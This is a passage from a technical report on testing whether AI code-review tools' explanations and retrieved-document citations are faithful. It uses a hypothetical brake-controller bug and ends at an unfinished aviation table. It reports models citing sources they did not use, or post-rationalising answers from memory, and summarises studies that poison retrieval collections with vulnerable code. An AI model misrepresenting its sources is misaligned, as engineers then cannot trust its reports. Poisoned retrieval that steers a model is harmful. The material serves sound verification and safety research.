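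Researchers can also use a description to intervene on a model. In one experiment, the descriptions indicated that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the descriptions, rebuilt an activation from each version and steered the model with the difference between the two activations. The line then ended with "mouse" about half the time.

An engineer could do the same with the brake-controller tool. If a description mentions a warning comment, the engineer could delete that phrase, rebuild the activations from the original and edited descriptions, and test whether the difference between them changes the verdict. If it does, the state influences the verdict, but the test would not establish what the state represents. As Šekrst and Geld point out in a similar case, the model may respond to the difference as it would to an added line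 in the prompt. Editing an unrelated phrase would be a sensible control.

Comparing the description with the tool's explanation is most useful when they disagree. If the description mentions the comment and the explanation doesn't, the engineer has good reason to test the comment. Agreement is weaker evidence, because modified copies of the same model produce both texts and may be biased towards the same plausible story.

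A description that leaves out the comment proves very little. Each of the Claude systems covers only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and the rebuilt activations miss 20% to 40% of the variation. The descriptions can also include invented details. In one example from Anthropic, a description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain it. An engineer can catch this kind of error by reading the prompt, but an invented claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to detect. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them with independent methods before fully trusting them.

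The method also takes a lot of compute, because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation. At 200 tokens each, describing one layer's activations for a 500-token prompt would take 100,000 tokens. A lens needs less compute because it uses a single linear map at each layer to read out the concepts the model represents there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that their J++ lens finds intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier lenses, though they present this as preliminary work. A lens might show that "unsafe" is active before the verdict, but the engineer would still need an intervention to find out whether it affects the verdict.

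Demand for such tools is growing because written reasoning may be getting less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model's activations directly.

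## Checking whether retrieved documents support and shaped an answer

A retrieved document exists outside the model, so an engineer can open it, compare it with the tool's report and remove it from the prompt. This makes a citation easier to check than a sentence about the model's reasoning. But comparing the document with the report shows only whether the two agree, so the engineer has to run an experiment to find out whether the document influenced the report.

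### From the query to the citation

The brake-controller tool's report cites the company's rule "Check the length of received data before copying it." Five steps lead to that citation:

1. The tool turns the function into a search query, such as "memcpy received message length".
2. The search component ranks passages from the company's documents by how well they match the query.
3. The tool puts the top few passages in the prompt and numbers them.
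4. The model writes its answer.
5. The model or a separate program attaches the citation.

The ranking can have several stages. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on Wikipedia questions that first fetched 30 passages per question using BM25, a formula that scores passages by the words they share with the query. A neural network then reranked them, and only the top five went into the prompt.

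Some systems write the whole answer and then search for a document that agrees with it. Wallat and colleagues point out that such a citation cannot reflect how the model produced the answer. A model that adds citations as it writes may cite the documents it used, but it isn't guaranteed to.

### Four checks

An engineer can divide retrieval-aware verification into four checks.

| Check | Question about the cited rule | What the engineer needs |
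|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Which document and version did it come from? | A log of the search and a snapshot of the text |
| Fitness | Does it apply to this code, and does it have authority? | Knowledge of the project and its standards |
| Support | Does it back the report's claim? | The passage and the claim |
| Use | Did it change the report? | A way to run the model again |

The log that Le and Le recommend would cover most of the provenance check. Without a snapshot of the standard, an engineer who opens it a year later may find that the rule has been reworded. The provenance check also catches citations to documents that do not exist.

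A genuine, current rule can still fail the fitness check, for instance if it comes from the standard for the company's website. The engineer should also check which words the citation is attached to. Wallat and colleagues describe a question about how long Gabby, a character in *The Choice*, was in a coma. The answer cited several documents for the words "novel" and "the choice", but none for "three months", the length of the coma. A review tool could likewise cite a manual to show that memcpy copies data, but cite nothing for the claim that len can exceed eight.

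Researchers usually automate the support check with a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that estimates whether one text implies another. The company's rule supports the claim that copying data without a length check breaks the standard, but only the code can show that this function lacks a check.

### How a supported citation can be unused

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Suppose a model answers "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and cites a document that contains the same sentence. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have learned the answer in training and then looked for a document that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. A support check gives the same result in both cases because the text is identical.

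The brake-controller tool could post-rationalise in the same way. The model probably doesn't need a company rule to find the defect, because its training data contains many warnings about unchecked memcpy calls. It could find the defect first and then cite the retrieved rule as support.

A document can also influence an answer without supporting it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah et al., 2024) distinguishes sources that cause a statement from sources that support it. If a standard limits messages to eight words and the model misreads this as eight bytes, the standard caused the claim about bytes but does not support it. An engineer who ran only the support check would learn that the claim was wrong, but not which document the model had misread.

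### Planting words in another document

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG, for post-rationalisation. They took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, added it to the end of a different document and asked the question again. The phrases were usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", so the altered document still did not answer the question. If the model cites the altered document, this suggests that it matches words instead of citing the source of its answer.

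This experiment had no control. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated it with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and subtracted how often the model cited the same document for the same claim when nothing was planted. The table shows how often each model cited the altered document on questions from the same dataset.

| Document that received the words | Command R+, no control | Qwen2.5-7B, control subtracted |
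|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the question | 12% | 10.8% |
| Relevant, but not cited before | 57% | 14.0% |
| Cited before for another statement | 55% | 13.0% |

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted. Wallat and colleagues included only cases in which the original statement reappeared in the new answer. In Khan and Bhuyan's control runs, the chosen words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers, so a similar filter could raise their 14.0% to 23% at most, still far below 57%. The models and citation procedures also differed, and we cannot separate these causes using the two experiments.

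The control matters most for documents that the model had already cited. Khan and Bhuyan selected these documents because the answer cited them, so the citation rate without the planting was 100%. After the planting, the model cited 79% to 90% of them, counting citations anywhere in the answer, which would look like severe post-rationalisation without the control.

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions, but their figure measures how easily wording can redirect a citation. In one example, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead. It may still have taken the answer from the article both times, in which case its first citation was faithful. The model may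 also have answered from memory even when its citation did not change.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited detectably more faithfully, and one was 3.0 percentage points worse on one dataset. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of seven points or more. However, it gave the agents fixed documents instead of letting them search.

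Activation patching suggests why wording has this effect. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They measured whether the model was more likely to follow its answer with the opening bracket of a citation or with a full stop. Copying the activation for "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other could restore or break the citation, although the question was the same in both. The model appears to mark a name that occurs in both the document and the question, which later makes a citation more likely.

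When van Dort and Heuss strengthened the components involved by 20%, the model supplied more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed, while its answers stayed about as accurate. The decision to cite can therefore change without much change in the answer. They did not measure how often the answers came from the documents, so the experiment does not show how often citations are unfaithful. A match between names is a sensible clue in these short prompts, where a document that mentions Uganda usually contains the answer, but it would be a worse one in a coding standard where dozens of rules mention memcpy.

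### Changing a fact in the documents

A more direct test alters the fact itself. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it with a false value throughout the passages and asked the question again. They concluded that the model had relied on the passages if it gave the false value, and on memory if it repeated the original.

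The experiment used 800 questions on each of six models. The share of answers from memory rose from 1.2% for the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% for the one with 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest share, at 15.7%. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for other claims, so a citation did not indicate where an answer came from.

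These rates depend on how believable the false date is.

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18–40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

They also depend on a scoring decision. In 140 cases, Qwen2.5-14B's answer included the false value, the true value and an objection that the source looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these as answers from the passages. Leaving them out raises the model's rate from 13.3% to 20%, which would put it above Llama.

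The test shows which source the model follows when the documents and its memory disagree. In ordinary use they often agree, and either may be enough to produce the answer. If the model keeps the original date after the edit, it could have answered from memory, but the passages may still have contributed to its first answer. Switching to the false date shows that the model will follow the passages, though it might have given the true date without them.

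Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect answers from memory by using NLI models to compare each claim with its cited passage. For Qwen2.5-7B, this gave an AUROC of 0.532, where 0.5 is guessing. A plain text search for the claimed value would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, because none of the 35 passages cited for claims from memory contained the value, while 96.5% of the passages cited for other claims did. The paper argues that no support check can work here, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is true when documents and memory agree, but this experiment had removed the agreement. The result mainly shows that these NLI models overlook wrong dates, which is worrying for anyone who uses one to check other values, such as buffer sizes.

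### Removing a document

Removing a document tests its influence without inventing a false fact. Let A be the answer, q the question and D everything in the prompt that the engineer might remove. The effect of an item d is

effect(d) = log P(A | q, D) − log P(A | q, D without d)

The engineer can calculate log P by running the model on the original answer and adding up the logarithms of the token probabilities, so the model does not need to write a new answer. In the brake-controller case, A could be the verdict "out-of-bounds write", and D would include the retrieved rule and the comment "TODO: unsafe". The following numbers are invented.

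| Prompt | Probability of the verdict | Effect of the missing item |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.90 | – |
| Without the cited rule | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Without the code comment | 0.30 | 1.10 |

An effect of 1.10 in natural logarithms means that the probability fell to a third of its original value. In one analysis, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a source as relevant only if removing it changed the probability by a factor of at least two. Only the comment meets that standard, so the citation of the rule passes the support check but fails the use check. The report also omits the comment.

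It is better for A to be one statement, scored given the text before it, than a whole report, which has a tiny probability because the model could have worded it in countless ways. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that scoring one statement this way can hide a document's indirect influence. If a document gives a person's year of birth and the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence follows from the first, so removing the document may barely change the second sentence's probability. Similarly, the sentence "This is an out-of-bounds write" may depend only on an earlier sentence that the rule prompted.

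Removal can also change the meaning of the text that remains. If a rule reads "It also applies to data from sensors", deleting the preceding sentence changes what "it" refers to. Replacing the rule with an unrelated one of similar length would be a useful control.

Even if removing a document has only a small effect, the model may have used it, because it may also have known the fact already. Abbas and colleagues found that removing one passage at a time was a weak way to tell answers drawn from memory from those drawn from the passages, with AUROCs of 0.541 to 0.667. Comparing the model's probabilities for the disputed token with and without all the passages raised the average AUROC to 0.79. They still consider this method too inaccurate to act on, because it mainly detects what the model knew rather than what it used.

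### When two documents contain the same rule

Suppose now that the verdict does depend on the rule, but the search has returned two copies of it, one from the coding standard and one from a project handbook. The probability of the verdict is 0.90 with either or both copies and 0.30 with neither. Removing either copy alone changes nothing, so the removal test gives each an effect of zero. An engineer might wrongly conclude that the rule played no part.

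A Shapley value, the measure that FeatureSHAP uses for parts of a prompt, avoids this mistake by averaging a document's contribution over every order in which the documents could be added. For two documents a and b, with v as the log-probability of the verdict,

value of a = ½ · [v(a) − v(neither)] + ½ · [v(a and b) − v(b)]

The standard raises the log-probability by 1.10 when it is added first and by nothing when it is added second, so its value is the average, 0.55. The handbook's value is also 0.55, and the two values add up to the total effect of 1.10.

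Each copy gets less credit as the number of copies grows. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) treats this as an advantage because it discourages publishers from repeating one another. But the paper is about sharing credit among publishers, and an auditor has a different aim. With ten copies, each would score only 0.11, and a rule that determined the verdict could look unimportant. Grouping identical passages and removing each group together would be safer.

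As with FeatureSHAP, each extra document doubles the number of runs. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that the calculation is feasible only for small numbers of documents, and that documents fetched for one query tend to overlap. *MaxShapley* (2025) describes a method that needs much less computation. It scores how well each source supports the main points of an answer and calculates Shapley values from those scores. These values divide credit for supporting the answer, but the method does not test whether the model used a source, because it never removes one and runs the model again.

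ContextCite reduces the computation needed for removal while still measuring how much the model uses each source. It runs the model on random selections of the sources, which are usually sentences, keeping each with probability one half. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the log-odds of the original answer from the sources present, and uses each source's weight in the formula as its score. A penalty sets most weights to zero. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

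Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using question-answering and summarisation tasks. With 32 runs, it matched or beat attention weights, gradients and text similarity at finding the sources whose removal most reduced the answer's probability. It also identified malicious instructions hidden in a document as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. Both models date from 2024, and the experiments did not cover code.

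Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear formula to fail when many sources contain the same information. If one copy has the same effect as several, a copy makes a difference only when the random selection leaves out all the others. The table gives each copy's share of the total effect, calculated from the method, assuming enough runs and ignoring the penalty.

| Copies of the rule | Removing one at a time | ContextCite's linear formula | Shapley value |
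|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 25% | 33% |
| 5 | 0% | 6% | 20% |

ContextCite therefore handles two copies but not five. Only one selection in 32 leaves out all five, so more than a third of 32-run sets would contain no such selection, and in those cases the method could not detect the rule's influence.

Knowledge from training acts as another copy of the retrieved rule, and editing the prompt can't remove it. If the model would have found the unchecked length without any rule, these methods will attribute little of the answer to the retrieved rule, even if the model also used it.

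### Attribution from the model's internals

MIRAGE, which Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced, traces individual words of an answer to documents. It has two steps:

1. It compares the model's probabilities for each token of the answer with and without the documents. It selects the tokens where the difference is unusually large for that answer.
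2. For each selected token, it finds the word the model would have preferred without the documents. It then uses gradients to estimate which document tokens most favoured the actual word over that alternative, and cites the documents that contain them.

In one example, the model Zephyr wrote that entering a code on a keypad can prevent false alarms, and cited a document. An NLI model accepted the citation, but in the document, the code only stops the siren after someone sets it off by accident. MIRAGE found that no document had influenced the sentence. The example is encouraging, though the NLI model also failed to check support properly.

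The larger tests do not establish that MIRAGE measures whether a model used a document. For short answers in five languages, people labelled whether each document supported the answer. MIRAGE agreed with those labels 83.4% of the time, or 86.7% after the researchers tuned it on labelled examples, while an NLI model given machine translations reached 84.2%. For longer answers, the researchers graded MIRAGE with an NLI model, so a high score again meant good support. A method that perfectly identified the documents a model used would score lower in these tests whenever the model relied on a document that did not support its answer.

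The first step of MIRAGE's untuned version compares each token with the others in the same answer, so it will usually select a few tokens even if the documents hardly affected any of them. An absolute threshold would avoid this, but the engineer would need labelled examples to set it.

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) uses two scores to detect answers that contradict the retrieved text or go beyond it. The first measures how similar the activation of the token being written is to those of the document tokens that an attention head focuses on. The second measures how much the model's feed-forward layers change its prediction of the next word. These layers process each token separately, and researchers believe they hold much of what the model learned in training. ReDeEP predicts a hallucination when the first score is low and the second is high.

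On RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked unsupported statements, ReDeEP's best version reached AUROCs of 0.75, 0.82 and 0.75 on three Llama models, 0.02 to 0.04 above the best competing method for each. In a separate experiment on Llama-2-7B, disturbing the attention heads and layers that ReDeEP relies on reduced the probability of correct answers more than disturbing other heads and layers did. This is evidence that those components matter, but it does not show which document shaped a particular answer. An answer from memory that happens to match the documents would also count as truthful in these tests. ReDeEP is therefore closer to a check, based on the model's internals, of whether the documents support an answer than to a test of whether the model used them.

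### ProbeRAG

A newer system, ProbeRAG, uses a probe on the model's activations to detect whether a retrieved statement conflicts with what the model learned in training. In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the probe on pairs of statements from a knowledge-editing dataset. Each pair contained an original fact and a version with a false change, such as a different country for a city.

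ProbeRAG has GPT-4o split the retrieved text into single statements and keeps those most similar to the question. The answering model processes each statement, and the probe uses the resulting activation to classify the statement as agreeing or conflicting with the model's memory. ProbeRAG then puts markers around the conflicting statements. It also fine-tunes the model to pay more attention to marked text, so that the model follows the documents when they contradict its memory.

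For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probe was 97.3% accurate on new examples from the same dataset and 82% to 88% accurate on three question-answering datasets. Original and altered facts also differ in truth and in how familiar they sound, so the probe may partly detect unusual statements. Testing it on statements that are true but unfamiliar to the model, or false but familiar to it, would help separate these possibilities.

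In the hardest part of the ConFiQA benchmark, each question comes with several false facts, and the right answer is the one that follows from them. Llama's F1 score was 5.0 without the documents, 28.0 with them and 89.2 with ProbeRAG. Llama almost never gives these answers from memory alone, so the improvement is good evidence that it used the documents more often.

Without the probe, the score on the same questions was still 81.4, so most of this gain came from the rest of the system. On another benchmark, FaithEval, *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* reports a score of 74.4 with the standard probe, 61.7 with no probe and 60.3 with one whose labels were guesses. Accurate conflict labels therefore helped the system give better answers.

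None of this tests an individual citation. The probe examines a retrieved statement before the model has answered, so its result is the same whether the model later uses the statement or ignores it. Extra attention to a statement doesn't prove that the model used it either. When the developers trained the model to attend more and more strongly to conflicting statements, its answers improved at first and then got worse.

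A conflict label could still help an engineer decide where to look. If a document conflicts with the model's memory and the answer follows the document, the document probably shaped the answer. If the two agree, an answer that matches both reveals little about its source. Suppose the company's standard limits brake messages to six bytes, although the buffer holds eight. If the tool's report objects to seven-byte messages and cites the standard, the tool almost certainly used the standard, unless the same limit appears elsewhere in the prompt. An engineer could test this directly by changing the limit to five in the retrieved text and running the tool again. Citing the general rule about checking lengths would not be similar evidence, because almost any model trained on code has seen that advice many times.

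## Retrieval checks in software tools

The brake-controller tool cites a coding rule, and other software tools retrieve weakness catalogues, interface documentation, code from the same project, past fixes and safety requirements. Researchers have removed or corrupted several of these to see how a model's code changes. Most of their experiments measure whether the code gets better or worse, which doesn't establish whether the code came from a cited source.

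### What the tools retrieve

Each kind of material can match a query well and still mislead the model. The table gives a hypothetical brake controller error for each kind.

| Retrieved material | How it could mislead the tool |
|---|---|
| Weakness catalogue | The entry for out-of-bounds reads resembles the one for writes, so the tool reports the wrong defect |
| Interface documentation | An old version gives a limit of eight bytes per message, but the current driver accepts 64 |
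| Code from the same project | A similar function safely copies data without a check because its caller has already checked the length |
| Past fixes | The search returns the code from before the fix, which is still vulnerable |
| Safety requirements | The limit applies to diagnostic messages, not brake messages |

*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes SecGent, which matches a programming task to CWE entries and adds their text to the prompt. The paper warns that security guidance can lead a model to remove required behaviour or add a defence that doesn't suit the task. In the brake controller, discarding every message longer than eight bytes would prevent the overflow but might also block a valid request to brake.

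SecGent avoids retrieving example code, but *SEEK* (Gadey and Tohn, 2026) proposes a system that does retrieve it and links the CWE catalogue to fixes for real vulnerabilities. One model predicts which weaknesses the requested code might have, and the system searches only the related parts of the catalogue. Another model checks the predictions and search results before the system generates any code. This should help when no stored document closely resembles the request, but it also makes a citation harder to interpret. If the model predicts an out-of-bounds write and the search then returns the entry for out-of-bounds writes, the citation partly reflects the model's guess.

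### The RAG studies that Le and Le reviewed

Four studies in the review by Le and Le concern RAG. The table gives what they list for each.

| Study | Subject | Evaluation listed | Faithfulness validated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureCoder | Writing code with guidance from the CWE | Benchmark | Partly |
| Yang and Chen | Code review | None named | Partly |
| XGraphRAG | Finding errors in graph-based RAG | Speed of detecting failures | No |
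| Min and Budnik | Verifying RAG for industrial automation | None named | No |

Le and Le do not explain individual ratings, but "partly" presumably means the researchers had only a proxy. For SecureCoder, which Zhao, Sun and colleagues presented in 2025, the proxy was probably the benchmark. A higher score with CWE entries in the prompt would show that the entries help on average, but would not test any single explanation. Le and Le name no measure for Yang and Chen's 2025 paper on code review, so the basis for its rating is unclear.

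Min and Budnik's 2025 paper is about verification and validation, but Le and Le rated it "no". A paper on verification can receive that rating because an engineer can verify that a RAG system gives right answers without testing whether the retrieved documents influenced them.

*XGraphRAG* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a debugging tool for systems that turn documents into a graph before searching them. In these systems, an LLM extracts names and relationships from the documents, merges them and writes summaries of related groups. The developer gives XGraphRAG a test question, the right answer and the facts that support it. An LLM judges the system's answer, and the tool then shows the reasoning steps behind that answer and the correct one, with the retrieved items each step relies on. Items that are missing from the steps behind the system's answer, or that don't belong there,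 are possible causes of an error.

In one example, the right answer was the European Commission, but the system answered "Meta". The developer traced part of the error to a passage about the Commission and the Israel-Hamas conflict. The passage switched between subjects and pronouns, and the LLM had failed to extract the relationship from it. This is a thorough check of provenance, but an LLM writes the list of items each step relied on, so the list is itself an explanation that may be unfaithful. Removing an item and rerunning the system would test the list. The example also uses news articles, although Le and Le classify XGraphRAG as a tool for testing and debugging software.

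### Removing or corrupting interface documentation

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed of these experiments in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*. They chose 1,017 functions from four less common Python libraries. In each task, a model saw a few lines of code and the expected output, and had to write the missing library call. They tested GPT-4o mini and three open models with up to 32 billion parameters, all now old.

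On the library Ibis, the models solved an average of 19.3% of tasks without documentation, 57.1% with the five pages the search ranked highest, and 74.2% with only the correct page. Chen and colleagues then damaged the pages and repeated the search. The table shows the relative change in the number of tasks solved, with the range across the four models. The researchers added Pandas, a popular library, for comparison.

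| Change to the documentation | Less common libraries | Pandas |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the code examples | −58% to −75% | −36% to −51% |
| Delete the list of parameters | 0% to +3% | −4% to +3% |
| Add a false prefix to the function's name in the examples | −5% to −37% | 0% to −20% |
| Rename the parameters in the text | −5% to −14% | 0% to −6% |

Deleting the examples also damaged the search, so the models may have relied on them less than the large drop suggests. The search component found the right page for 72% to 94% of the tasks with examples and for at most a third without them. When Chen and colleagues supplied the correct page directly, deleting the examples lowered the larger Qwen model's success rate from 79–90% to 56–84%, depending on the library.

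The examples were also unusually helpful because each page included the one from which the researchers had made the task, so a model could copy the answer. For 133 functions in the library Ivy, the researchers replaced that example with one showing a different use. All four models did better when this replacement was deleted, with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite rising from 69.2% to 79.7% and the larger Qwen model from 83.5% to 84.2%. The models had often copied a pattern that did not fit the task. A review tool could make the same mistake if it retrieved a function that needs no length check and assumed that the brake controller needs none either.

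Of these changes, renaming the parameters is the closest to supplying documentation for the wrong version. Its small effect is not very reassuring, because the examples still showed the correct usage and Python often lets a call leave out parameter names. An outdated page may have outdated examples too. In the brake controller, an old limit on message length would not even cause a compilation error.

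### Similar code and vulnerable examples

In *What to Retrieve for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation?*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested what helps a model write a function for an existing project. They supplied the preceding code from the same file, the project functions that the correct solution calls, and similar code from elsewhere in the project, separately and in every combination. The table shows the percentage of tasks for which a single attempt passed all the tests, on the benchmarks RepoExec and CoderEval.

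| Added to the task | GPT-4o mini: RepoExec | GPT-4o mini: CoderEval | Gemini 1.5 Flash: RepoExec | Gemini 1.5 Flash: CoderEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.6 | 18.3 | 16.9 | 17.4 |
| Similar code | 16.9 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 13.5 |
| Same file | 29.0 | 30.4 | 31.0 | 23.0 |
| Same file and functions to call | 37.8 | 36.5 | 38.6 | 25.2 |
| All three | 29.9 | 19.6 | 32.7 | 22.2 |

Adding similar code to the other two sources made the results worse in all four cases, by as much as 17 percentage points. Gu and colleagues had even used the correct solution to find the similar code, which a real tool cannot do. They attribute the harm to snippets that resemble the target but do something different. However, five extra snippets make the prompt longer, and length alone can worsen a model's output. Replacing the snippets with unrelated code of the same length would separate the two explanations.

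*Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) reports that, with a single poisoned (vulnerable) example and one particular search component, about 48% of the code that CodeLlama wrote was vulnerable. The effect of the poisoning is only the difference between this rate and the rate with a clean collection. Adding more poisoned examples made the code less secure but hardly changed its similarity to the reference solutions, so a team that monitored only similarity would not notice the problem.

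*CodePoisonRAG* (2026) has a better control. It put vulnerabilities back into 85 repaired Java and C functions and added the vulnerable versions to a collection of 12,053 repaired functions. In the control condition, it instead added matching safe functions with the same mix of languages and weakness types. This control accounts for the fact that any new document can displace others from the search results. If the model writes more vulnerable code only in the poisoned condition, the vulnerabilities in the retrieved examples are the likely cause.

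The nearest evidence on requirements comes from *SpecCoder* (2026), in which a model writes a specification before it writes the code. The specification is not retrieved, but the researchers edited it as an engineer could edit a retrieved document. On the APPS benchmark, the model solved 17.0% of tasks with an empty specification and 13.2% with one whose numerical limits or input and output requirements were wrong. A false requirement can therefore be worse than none, and the drop also suggests that the model was using the text.

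All of these experiments concern writing code. A review tool such as *SecureReviewer*, which bases its comments on retrieved security knowledge, could respond differently to a false document because it also has the code to check it against. In vulnerability detection, Lu and colleagues' coding agents did well after searching the surrounding project, but the study compared whole systems and did not isolate the effect of any retrieved file.

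### Better code and the source of an answer

An improvement in the average does not show which answers depended on the documents, but results from Chen and colleagues put a lower bound on how many did. On Ibis, the larger Qwen model solved 23.0% of the tasks without documentation and 67.0% with it. Even if it still solved every task it had solved without documentation, at least 66% of its correct answers with documentation were on tasks it had previously failed. It almost certainly solved those tasks because of the retrieved pages.

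On Pandas, the same model solved 61.9% of tasks without documentation and 89.2% with it. It must have solved at least 51.1% of the tasks both ways, so it could have solved from memory at least 57% of the tasks it solved with documentation. If it had cited a Pandas page each time, more than half of those citations would have been to pages it did not need, though it might still have used them. For a model that already knows to check lengths, the company rule is more like the Pandas documentation than the Ibis documentation.

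The security studies also raise the possibility that any reminder about security helps. *Retrieve, Refine, or Both?* compares retrieved security guidelines with a method in which the model repeatedly criticises and revises its own code, and finds that they perform about equally well. A model that can improve its code without a guideline may already have learned what the guideline contains. In *Give LLMs a Security Course*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that their system, CodeGuarder, makes code safer even when its collection lacks security knowledge for the target language. Lessons from other languages may carry over, or the retrieved text may work only as a reminder about security.

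Al Mamun and Uddin partly address this by comparing SecGent with the coding agent Claude Code, which they prompted to write secure code. SecGent scored over 6% higher on their measure of code that is both functional and secure. But the two systems differ in more than the CWE entries. A cleaner test would change only the entries in SecGent, replacing each with one for an unrelated weakness.

To test a single answer, an engineer can again change a detail in the retrieved text, such as the message limit in a past fix. If the tool's repairs change to match, the past fix determined that detail, but it may not have influenced the decision to add a check.

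### What a tool has to record

All these tests require running the tool again under known conditions. Le and Le propose logging prompts, model versions, AI agents' actions and human approvals along with the search results, but observe that tools still log explanations inconsistently.

Suppose the brake-controller tool reported the out-of-bounds write in March and kept only its report and the citation. In September, an engineer wants to know whether the cited rule influenced the report. By then the company has reworded the rule and copied the old wording into a project handbook, and the tool's supplier has updated the model. The engineer repeats the search, removes the reworded rule from the prompt and gets the same report.

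We can infer almost nothing about March from this result. The rule may have had no influence then, the handbook may now supply the same advice, or the new model may find the defect without help. Checking each possibility would require a different missing record.

| Missing record | What the engineer cannot find out |
|---|---|
| Search query | What the tool was looking for |
| Snapshot of the search index | Which other documents the search could have found in March |
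| Document versions | Which wording of the rule the tool retrieved |
| Ranks | Whether the rule was the best match or a poor one |
| Final prompt | Whether the rule reached the model, and what else the model read |
| Model version | Whether a change in the report comes from the edit or from a new model |

The final prompt is the most useful of these records. With the prompt and the same model, the engineer can delete the rule and measure the effect without repeating the search. Search ranks can't replace the prompt because they don't show whether the model received the rule. The search may have ranked the rule fourth when the tool passed only three documents to the model, and a separate program may have added the citation afterwards. The log should also mark where each document starts and ends in the prompt, so that the engineer can remove exactly the text being tested.

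Even a complete prompt is not enough to make two scores comparable if other settings have changed. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists seven things that define a test: the code and task, the context, the model, its tools and permissions, the checks on its output, the number of retries, and any human help. Two scores are directly comparable only if researchers control or analyse the differences in all seven. For the brake controller, a tool allowed three attempts in March and one in September could fail to repeat its report solely because it had fewer attempts.

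A repeatable check also doesn't require identical text. In an experiment outside software, *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) compared 147 pairs of runs with exactly the same prompt. The wording matched in 88.4% of pairs, but the number of correct answers was almost the same, at 115 and 114. Requiring identical text would have rejected about one valid repetition in nine, so it is better to compare how often the report appears with and without the rule.

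The edits should be recorded too. When the same researchers tried to corrupt all three passages in a prompt by changing numbers, they succeeded in 6% of cases, because most of the passages had no suitable number. Someone who logged only the intended edit might conclude that the model had ignored a false document, when in fact the document had not changed. *RAGStress* (2026), a benchmark for RAG with damaged documents, stores the type and severity of the corruption with each document.

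Tools with several stages need a longer log. In a system such as SEEK, a document can influence which other documents the tool selects, and removing it from the final prompt doesn't undo that influence. With graph-based RAG, the prompt may contain a summary that an LLM wrote from many documents, so a snapshot of the coding standard doesn't show what the model read. To remove the rule completely, the engineer would have to rebuild the graph without it, which can take hundreds or thousands of LLM calls. The output of those calls can also vary, so the engineer would need to rebuild the graph with the rule as well, to see how much the report changes when nothing has been removed.

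## What these checks can contribute to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The team building the brake controller could add the results of causal probing or document removal to its safety case. But the standards for software tools focus on whether a tool's mistake could reach the product and whether anything would catch it first.

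### Tool qualification in aviation

Developers of aircraft software usually follow the standard DO-178C, and its companion, DO-330, covers the tools they use. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, accepts DO-330 as a way to qualify a tool (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017).

Qualifying a tool lets a team count its results towards certifying a specific aircraft system. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informational paper from a user group, a tool needs qualification only if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. Compilers usually don't need it, because developers test the compiled program.

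The effort depends on how critical the software is and on what harm the tool's errors could do. The table gives the tool qualification level (TQL) for each combination, following LDRA's *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing*. Software level A is the most critical.

| Role of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
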